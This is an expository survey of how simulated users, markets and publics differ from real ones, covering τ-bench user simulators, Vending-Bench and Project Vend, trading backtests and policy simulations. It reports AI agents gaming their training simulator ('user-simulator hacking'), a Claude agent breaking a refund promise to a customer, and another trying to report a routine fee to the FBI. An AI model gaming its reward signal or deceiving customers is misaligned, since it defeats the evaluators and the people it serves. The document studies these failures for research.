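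## Language-model agents with simulated customers and in a simulated shop

Language models can also work as customer-service agents. To train and test these agents without paying people to talk to them, researchers usually have a second language model, called the user simulator, play the customer. Most user simulators are general-purpose chat models with written instructions, so unlike the imitation-learned players in the cooking and investment games, they do not learn from records of the people they replace.

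A common test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It covers customer service for an airline and an online shop. Each task has a database of bookings or orders, a set of company rules, and an instruction given only to the simulated customer, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The simulated customer writes the first message based on this instruction. The two then exchange messages until the conversation ends, and the agent can use tools to look up or change information in the database. The agent passes if the final state of the database matches the expected one.

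The agent has to find out what the customer wants by asking. The database and tools are ordinary software and behave the same way for every customer, so the simulator's prediction of what a customer would write next is the part of the environment most likely to be wrong.

### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator with 451 people recruited on Prolific, who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

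They summarize how closely a simulator resembles people in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores cover the customer's behaviour: style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. Another compares how often the agent succeeds, and the last compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give the agent. For each behaviour, the program measures how common it is among people and in the simulator, and calculates:

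likeness = 100 × 2 × smaller value ÷ (sum of both values)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a likeness of 48.

People scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o scored 71.2, and its messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
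| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers often put all the details in one message, including their full name, email address, order number and order date. A person might write only that they need help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely suggested trying something else. (The counts come from word lists, so they include some complaints that had nothing to do with a mistake.)

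Customers like these make the agent's job easier, because it rarely has to work out what is missing or deal with an annoyed customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The two rose together among OpenAI's GPT models but not reliably in other families. Four small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour did worse, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent also succeeded less often with them than with people. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues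 attribute these results to the small models' trouble following complicated instructions.

Telling a simulator how people behave did not solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behavior more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A simulated customer can sound unlike a real one and still be about as hard to serve. GPT-4o, playing the customer, scored only 31.5 for style. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people.

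The success rates are also less certain than they look. People considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed the database check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some tasks have known faults, and a participant who forgot part of the instruction could have left the database in the wrong state even if the agent made no mistake. Some of the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% may therefore come from how people played their roles.

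Zhou and colleagues did not train the agent, so their results don't show that an agent exploited a simulator. The human trials also used only one agent, so they can't show whether simulators rank agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then check the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

### An agent that learned its simulator's habits

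Training gives an agent many chances to find replies that work only on the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem, which it calls user-simulator hacking. The paper's system generates training tasks in the style of τ-bench, and the researchers used some of these tasks to train two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both copies, at a temperature of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other.

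As in the Doom experiment, a low temperature makes the model more predictable. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulator nearly always picks the most likely word, so it responds to the same message in almost the same way each time. An agent can then learn which phrases get a helpful answer.

The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained at 1.0. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents at different stages of training on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. When DeepSeek played the customer, the scores of the agent trained at 0.1 stayed high throughout. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The scores of the agent trained at 1.0 stayed stable or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the agent trained at 0.1.

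The decline probably occurred because the agent had adapted to DeepSeek's way of answering. Unfamiliar tasks can't explain it, because the agent did well on the same tasks with DeepSeek. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned phrases that draw out extra hints, but they infer this from the pattern of scores and give no example of such a phrase. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment does not show how the agent would have done with people.

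The same problem complicates the main result in *LOGIGEN*. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model before training. Zeng and colleagues describe this as competitive with GPT-5, which scored 80.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both the agent's training and its test, while GPT-4.1 simulated the customer in GPT-5's test. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that changing the simulated customer can change the result.

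### Why longer conversations are riskier

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far an agent's return with a simulator can differ from its return with people. It resembles the simulation lemma. If the simulator's error is the same at every turn, the limit is:

gap between simulated and real return ≤ R × δ × H(H + 1)/2

H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward for a turn, and δ measures how much the simulator's replies differ from a person's in the same situation. The limit grows roughly with the square of H, from 15Rδ for five turns to 210Rδ for twenty.

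The error δ is an average over the conversations that a particular agent has with people, so it can change when the agent does. Suppose a simulator usually replies like a person but accepts any proposal that begins with an apology. An agent that rarely apologizes will seldom encounter the error. If training teaches it to apologize before every proposal, δ rises even though the simulator has not changed. A likeness score measured with one agent, such as that of Zhou and colleagues, may therefore not hold for an agent trained against the simulator.

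Wang and colleagues are most concerned about simulators that agree too easily. If an assistant suggests a bad edit to a document, a person would probably reject it. But a simulated user may accept it and thank the assistant, and training then rewards the bad edit.

### Assistants tested on people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different user simulators and then let people use the assistants. All the assistants started as the same Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. One simulator was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, instructed to play a user. Another was the same 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Two other language models scored each simulated conversation, and the average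 score was the assistant's reward in training.

For the human test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each turn, for at least five turns, they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The table shows their choices beside the scores from simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

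| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one (the 95% confidence interval for how often they preferred it is 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both of these, choosing it over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

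The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had also gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, which was not used in its training. An improvement that carries over to a second simulator is therefore weak evidence that people will notice an improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning to produce responses that the language-model judges score highly, which would raise the score with any simulator. But people did not find this assistant worse than the untrained one, so the training mostly failed to help, whereas Zeng and colleagues saw performance fall.

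Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of real user requests, with different language models as judges. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9%, and giving the simulator random personalities, such as an impatient one, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time.

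A larger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. The 32-billion-parameter version produced an assistant that won 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. A role-playing simulator based on a newer model of the same size gave no clear improvement.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in how closely simulators' writing matches real users'. On a score where 1 means that the two match on ten statistical measures, role-playing Gemma models fell from 0.59 to 0.51 as they grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, while Gemma models fine-tuned on WildChat rose from 0.75 to 0.86. A larger chat model may write clearer, more helpful text without writing more like a hurried user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model can fit the recorded messages more closely.

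The human trial tested small assistants that helped with writing and had no tools or company rules, so the effect could differ for customer service. Still, it compared simulators by people's opinions of the resulting assistants, which neither a likeness score nor a test with another simulator can measure.

### A simulator trained to be difficult

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator meant to behave more like real users. They fine-tuned Qwen models on human conversations and on users' accounts of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 difficult habits, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the request, or not answering a request for clarification.

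Phan and colleagues also measured how much an agent's success rate on τ-bench depends on the customer simulator. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when three leading commercial models played the customer, compared with a reported 63.6% with people. With simulators trained for the purpose, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. But Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for people with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the difference comes from the newer agent rather than easier customers.

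To test whether MIMESIS was useful for training, the researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and another with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS. They then tested both agents with nine other simulators in eight environments, three of them new to the agents. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with every simulator, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

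Adding a form of coaching raised the average to 31.1. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and another model uses both to write a note on how the agent's last reply could have been better. Training then gives more weight to the words in that reply that the agent would have been more likely to use if it had seen the note. The agent does not see the notes when it talks to users.

All nine test users were language models. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the gain depends on one simulator's behavior, but they may all behave in some ways that people don't. Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator had also produced a gain with an unfamiliar simulator, but people did not notice the gain.

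### Customers who leave things out

If simulated customers are too informative, a simple remedy is to remove some of what they write. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this by randomly replacing sentences in the simulator's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The simulator still received its complete messages, so it had no information about what the agent had missed. Randomly replacing sentences in this way resembles domain randomization for robots.

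Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters were trained on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, with gpt-oss-120b simulating the customer. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% removed | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
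| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% removed | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent performed worse when sentences were missing from the customer's messages. Training with such customers did not improve results by more than the normal variation between runs, even when the agent later faced the same kind of customer. Removing sentences at random takes away information that the agent needs to earn the reward, so a failed conversation gives little indication of whether the agent made a mistake or never received an important detail.

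Telling the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask for missing information five times as often but had little effect on their success. Asking one question at the right moment helped far more than asking whenever something was missing, but the agents were poor at recognizing what information they lacked.

Bao and colleagues got better results by having the agent write down, before each action, what the task requires, what is missing and how it is getting it. The training method uses these notes to find and compare turns at similar points in different conversations, so it can credit a useful question instead of rewarding every turn of a successful conversation equally. On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences removed, the smaller model reached 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for the standard method.

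These tests also used only simulated customers. Random gaps in what a customer says differ from real omissions, because people tend to leave out what they think is obvious or don't know is relevant. Real customers may also get annoyed when the agent asks for the missing information. An agent that handles random gaps may therefore still have trouble with real customers.

### A vending machine and a real shop

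An agent that runs a business has to predict how customers and suppliers will behave over weeks or months. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs built a simulated vending business for such an agent to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds products, orders them from suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, while the customers are only a formula that calculates sales from the prices, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the choice of products.

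In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of about $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the same task ended with $844. But Claude's worst run finished with less than the starting $500. Some runs failed after a small mistake, such as when an agent acted as if an order had already arrived. In one run, Claude treated the daily fee as fraud and tried to report it to the FBI.

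Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop, which Anthropic describes in *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

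Many of the losses came from conversations with customers, which the simulation lacked. Employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free items. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claude stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. It offered employees a discount even though nearly all its customers were employees. It also made errors that could have shown up even with customers who never spoke, such as charging $3 for a drink that was free from a nearby fridge. Anthropic suggested that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, and that it needed better tools and instructions.

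The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. The shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and expanded to New York and London. Another agent acted as its chief executive. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures that made the shop's agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and said the chief executive helped little.

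People could still talk the agent into bad decisions. The Wall Street Journal put a version of it in its newsroom in late 2025. Journalists persuaded it to give away products, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also changed the simulation in Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025. It runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average balance of about $8,018. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. That saved a few dollars in the simulation, but a real customer could dispute the charge, complain to others or stop buying.

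The difference between the simulated profit and the real loss does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because the original Vending-Bench result and the first phase of Project Vend used different Claude models, tools and starting amounts. The office customers were also unusual, since many of them worked on AI and enjoyed testing the agent. Vending-Bench reports averages over several runs, while the first phase was a single run in one shop. The improvement in the second phase is just as hard to attribute to any one cause, because the model, the tools and the procedures all changed.

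There is also no evidence that Claude had learned to exploit Vending-Bench, as Zeng and colleagues' agent apparently did with DeepSeek. The simpler explanation is that the simulation left out bargaining, which was one of the hardest parts of the real job. A test of this would run the same agent twice with the same tools and stock, first with silent simulated customers and then with ones that can ask for a discount.

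## Trading rules chosen on past prices

A backtest simulates the market by running a trading rule on historical prices and adding up what the rule would have earned. Traders have used backtests for decades, so researchers can compare the predicted returns of hundreds of strategies (their profits in the backtest) with their true returns (their profits in later markets).

The prices in a backtest are real, but they record only one of the many ways prices could have moved, and a rule can fit chance patterns in that record. Using a strategy also changes the market, because its orders move prices and other traders copy it or bet against it.

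### The best of many worthless rules

Analysts usually compare trading rules by their Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess returns) × √(number of returns per year)

The excess return is what the rule earns above a safe investment such as government bills. A rule whose daily excess return averages 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.79 over a year of 252 trading days.

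A short backtest measures this ratio poorly. If a rule is worthless, so that its true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio in a one-year backtest still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. In a backtest of y years, the standard deviation is 1/√y. An analyst who tries many worthless rules and keeps the best will therefore find one that looks good, which is the optimizer's curse again. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, call this backtest overfitting and give an approximate formula for the best Sharpe ratio to expect from N independent worthless rules:

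expected best ≈ [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))] ÷ √y

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. For ten rules and one year, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.963) is 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57. (The exact figure is 1.54.) The formula gives these values for longer searches and backtests:

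| Worthless rules tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1-year backtest | Best Sharpe ratio, 5-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

A longer price history reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. With two years of prices, trying seven rules is enough for the best one to have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 1 by chance. Bailey and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a backtest without knowing how many rules the analyst tried, which analysts almost never report.

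They also searched for a seasonal rule in about four years of random prices. The rule had four settings: the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations entered on the 11th business day, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. In a test that ignored the search, the probability that the rule was worthless was less than 1%. The formula gives 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, but many of these combinations made nearly the same trades. It gives about 1.27 for 100 independent rules.

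When many trading rules are all worthless, picking the one with the best past returns is worse than picking at random only if good luck in the past makes bad results more likely later. Bailey and colleagues simulated this by forcing every rule to have the same average return over the whole period. A rule that did well in the first half then had to do badly in the second, so the rule with the best backtest did worst afterwards. Returns that drift back towards a long-run level had a similar effect. Bailey and colleagues argue that such patterns are common in finance, but their results come from simulated prices and do not measure how often real strategies reverse in this way.

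### 888 algorithms after their backtests

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for developing and backtesting trading strategies. Each algorithm could be tested on at least six months of market data that did not exist when its author designed it.

The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted later performance, explaining less than 2.5% of the variation. Measures of risk, including volatility and the largest fall from a peak, were better predictors, as was whether the algorithm hedged against market-wide moves. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it was not trained on. A portfolio of algorithms selected using the model did significantly better than a portfolio of those with the highest backtest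 Sharpe ratios.

The gap between backtest and later performance was wider for algorithms backtested more often, as the formula predicts. This is a correlation, and authors who ran many backtests may have differed in other ways, such as by writing more complicated algorithms.

The 2.5% figure also makes the backtests look worse than they were, because six months is too short to measure the true Sharpe ratio precisely. An estimate from six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios varied across algorithms with a standard deviation of 1, even knowing them exactly would explain only about a third of the variation in the six-month results, though that is still far more than the backtests explained.

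Strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted also performed worse in the live period than in the backtest. In a study of 215 such strategies, summarized by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2018), the median decline in performance was 73%.

### What remains of published predictors

A strategy can do worse after its backtest because the backtest was lucky or because other traders have started using it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate these two causes. They collected 97 variables that academic papers had shown to predict which stocks would do better than others. For each variable, they measured a portfolio's return during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

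Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 1% a month in the original sample would therefore have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Overfitting can explain the first drop, since few traders would have read the paper yet. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some traders may have learned of the predictor early. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

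After publication, returns held up better in portfolios of stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a known pattern costs investors more. This supports the explanation that returns fell because investors traded on the published patterns. Returns also fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this fits both trading and luck as causes, because a high return attracts more money and is also more likely to be partly luck.

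*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a later study of published predictors, finds that the decline in a predictor's Sharpe ratio grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication, and that the year alone explained 30% of the differences between predictors. The cause is again ambiguous, because later papers could draw on more earlier searches but also appeared when more investors were ready to act on them. The other useful warning signs were measures of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor.

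If overfitting accounts for at most 26% of the original return, most of the return these researchers found was real. That is a much better record than the Quantopian algorithms had. But McLean and Pontiff averaged across portfolios of stocks and many predictors, while Wiecki and colleagues tried to forecast individual algorithms from a few months of results.

### Language models that know what happened next

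Since 2023, researchers have built many trading agents that use language models to process prices and news and choose what to buy. Testing these agents on past prices introduces a problem that did not arise with older trading rules. If the test covers a period before the model's training data ends, the model may have learned from that data which stocks rose.

Several tests show that models remember prices. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1% for dates before its cutoff but made far larger errors for later dates. *StockBench* (2025) found that GPT-5 could describe Apple's share price in 2021 without searching the web, so the benchmark covers only recent months.

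In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on Nasdaq-100 stocks from before and after that cutoff. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

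This comparison alone cannot show that memory caused the decline. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also change between the two periods in such tests. Even if the index rises by a similar amount in both periods, quite different stocks can drive the rise. The agents' designers may also have chosen settings that suited earlier years. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem, one of the five agents, was set to whichever attitude to risk earned the most during the test.

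Li and colleagues have other evidence that the agents rely on memory. They falsified the earnings reports, price histories and technical indicators given to the agents for January 2022 to June 2023, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Agents that ignored their inputs for some other reason would give the same result, so the fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They trained two small models on market data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

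A model can also memorize outcomes without using them in its forecasts. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after its training cutoff. But when the model was given market data, adding the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts of the next 20 days.

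Wang also had models trade the same periods twice, once with real names and dates and once with both disguised. Across 43 pairs of runs, the undisguised runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the models held more stock. The size of the leak therefore depends on how an agent uses the model, and a test of recall does not measure it. Disguising names does not fully prevent the leak, since a model may recognize a famous crash from the prices.

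### News that arrives before its publication

A backtest can also give a trading rule information from the future if it matches news to prices by calendar date, as many do. If a company announces good results at 16:05, after the New York market closes at 16:00, such a backtest lets the rule buy at the closing price, five minutes before the announcement.

Wang measured the effect for 2026 with a rule that bought a stock for one day after news of good results or a better outlook, and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines by date and traded at the closing price, but lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used publication times and traded at the next opening price. Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

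The benchmark also checks for such leaks by replaying an agent's recorded decisions in copies of the market where all prices and headlines after a cut-off day are random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught all of them when the cut-off was a day on which the agent traded. When the cut-offs were at fixed points in the year, it missed every leak of a day or less in the 2026 runs.

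With these leaks closed, Wang found no sign of skill in 91 runs by six models, which traded 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang measured skill by alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from holding the market and common types of stock. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, and no run had an alpha reliably different from zero. Only an alpha of roughly 14% would have stood out from chance in a single year, but a much smaller one would have shown up in the average over all the runs.

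A ranking based on one run of each model will also partly reflect luck. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### When a program does the searching

Language models can also write trading rules, backtest them and revise them, which makes a long search easy. An agent may run dozens of backtests before its user sees a result. A standard correction for such a search is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the best result with a threshold that rises with the number of rules tried and how much their results varied. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) recorded every trial in an experiment with such an agent and found that the threshold rose faster than the best Sharpe ratio.

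Few developers make this correction. Xu and colleagues found it in none of the 18 studies of language-model traders they reviewed. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) reports that current programs for discovering strategies do not raise their standard for accepting a rule as they try more rules.

The correction does not detect leaks of future data. *What survives honest evaluation?* describes a rule that was deliberately given access to future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed the deflated Sharpe test and another test for overfitting because both check whether a lucky search could explain the result, and this result came from the leak. The remedy was to give the agent only tools that exclude future data.

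### Trading after the backtest

Tests on live markets cannot leak future data, but they also cannot be repeated under the same market conditions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 language models on live data for 50 days, and Wang notes that nobody can repeat that test with a newer model. A cheaper option is paper trading, in which an agent places imaginary orders at live prices.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) tested the same methods in backtests, in paper trading and with real money. The methods included conventional machine learning, reinforcement learning and language models. Good backtests did not reliably lead to good results later. Paper trading was closer to real trading but still differed from it meaningfully, and no method kept beating the market with real money.

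Language models' memory cannot fully explain such declines. In *AlphaCrafter* (2026), conventional neural networks trained on market data also did well in backtests but much worse in paper trading through a real brokerage. *AlphaCrafter* attributes the drop to overfitting and changes in the market.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of language-model agents trading with real money. For 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 accounts traded the cryptocurrency ether for small, speculative tokens. The median account lost about half its money, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again cost more than 4% of the money involved. These results do not show that a backtest had predicted a profit.

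Barton and colleagues also followed a later group of agents, most of which traded on paper. The agents lost $217,000 in total over about seven weeks. The paper-trading system filled every order at the current price, charged nothing for holding a leveraged position, and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have. These errors all favoured the agents, so they would probably have lost more with real money.

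## Rehearsing strategy against simulated governments and publics

A government or company that wants to know how others will react to a plan can first test it on people playing their roles, as armed forces have long done in wargames. Researchers now also have language models play governments, firms, voters and survey respondents. Using models is much cheaper than using people, so a planner could rehearse thousands of strategies and keep the one with the best simulated result.

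The main studies measure how accurately simulated players match real people or the public record. They don't search for the best strategy in a simulation and then try it on a real institution, so they don't test whether such a strategy would transfer. As with robots and trading rules, that search would probably run into larger errors than these comparisons do.

Accuracy also depends on what the simulation has to predict. The average response of a large group is easiest, since mistakes about individuals can cancel out. The response of a particular person or organisation is harder, and the course of a negotiation or crisis is harder still, because each reaction changes the situation for the next.

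### Average responses

In a survey experiment, participants read one of several texts, such as different arguments for a policy, and then answer the same questions. The effect of a text is the difference it makes to the average answer. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as members of these samples would and calculated the effects from its answers. These predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

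Memorized results are unlikely to explain all of this. A later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, notes that many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

As with the robot simulators, a high correlation supports the ranking of messages more than the exact figures. Someone could use the predictions to choose between two messages, but should be wary of forecasts of how many people the chosen message would persuade.

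Field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, are a harder test than surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with 78% accuracy. The predictions were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which often matter in politics. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

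*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing human participants with simulated ones sometimes works but is unreliable. It recommends using a model's predictions alongside human data.

### Individual people

A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one real person and is meant to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) finds that this information improves predictions, but that the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is still modest, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

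Another study of digital twins reports a much higher correlation because it compares each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. If nearly everyone supports clean water and opposes doubling taxes, a twin that gives the average answer to every question will do well for almost anyone without capturing anything particular about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* takes one question at a time and compares answers across people, which tests whether the twins can tell supporters from opponents. A planner needs this second kind of accuracy to predict which members of a committee will object.

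The best-known result on simulating individuals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024), which built agents from two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. On the General Social Survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This score is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent with this score gets 68% right.

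### Laws and the organisations they affect

Researchers can test simulations of governments and companies against public records. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) did this for laws and regulations on artificial intelligence. They collected 1,233 measures, along with lobbying disclosures, company filings and other documents. For 679 of the measures, human annotators recorded which organisations were affected, what those organisations did and whether they gained or lost. Models then made predictions for measures from 2024 onwards.

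The table compares their scores with those of simple rules. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that the model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the correct answers and makes few false predictions. For example, if an organisation took three actions and the model predicts two, only one of which is correct, its F1 score is 0.4.

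| Prediction | Score | Simple rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a measure passes | Balanced accuracy | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone | 0.80 from the measure, 0.89 with earlier events added |
| Whether it helps or harms each party | F1 | 0.39, always the more common answer | 0.77 |
| What each party does in public | F1 | 0.12, always "comply" | 0.13–0.15, or 0.18–0.25 with the party's record added |

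The jurisdiction alone predicted passage better than the model did from the measure itself. The scores may also be inflated, because the summaries of most US bills revealed the outcome. Given only the titles of 329 US bills, the models had a balanced accuracy between 0.51 and 0.55.

Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. Le and colleagues relied mainly on a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six questions about events from 2023 or later. Backtests of language-model traders have the same problem. For a cleaner test, Le and colleagues have stored predictions for 68 pending measures and will score those predictions after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

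The last row of the table matters most for rehearsing a strategy, because a strategy depends on what other parties do. The models were only slightly better than always predicting compliance, and they did best when they had a record of the party's past actions. In about half the test cases, the party took no public action. Qwen, which had the highest score, recognised only about 1% of these cases when given this record. A planner that rehearsed against Qwen would prepare for many reactions that would not happen.

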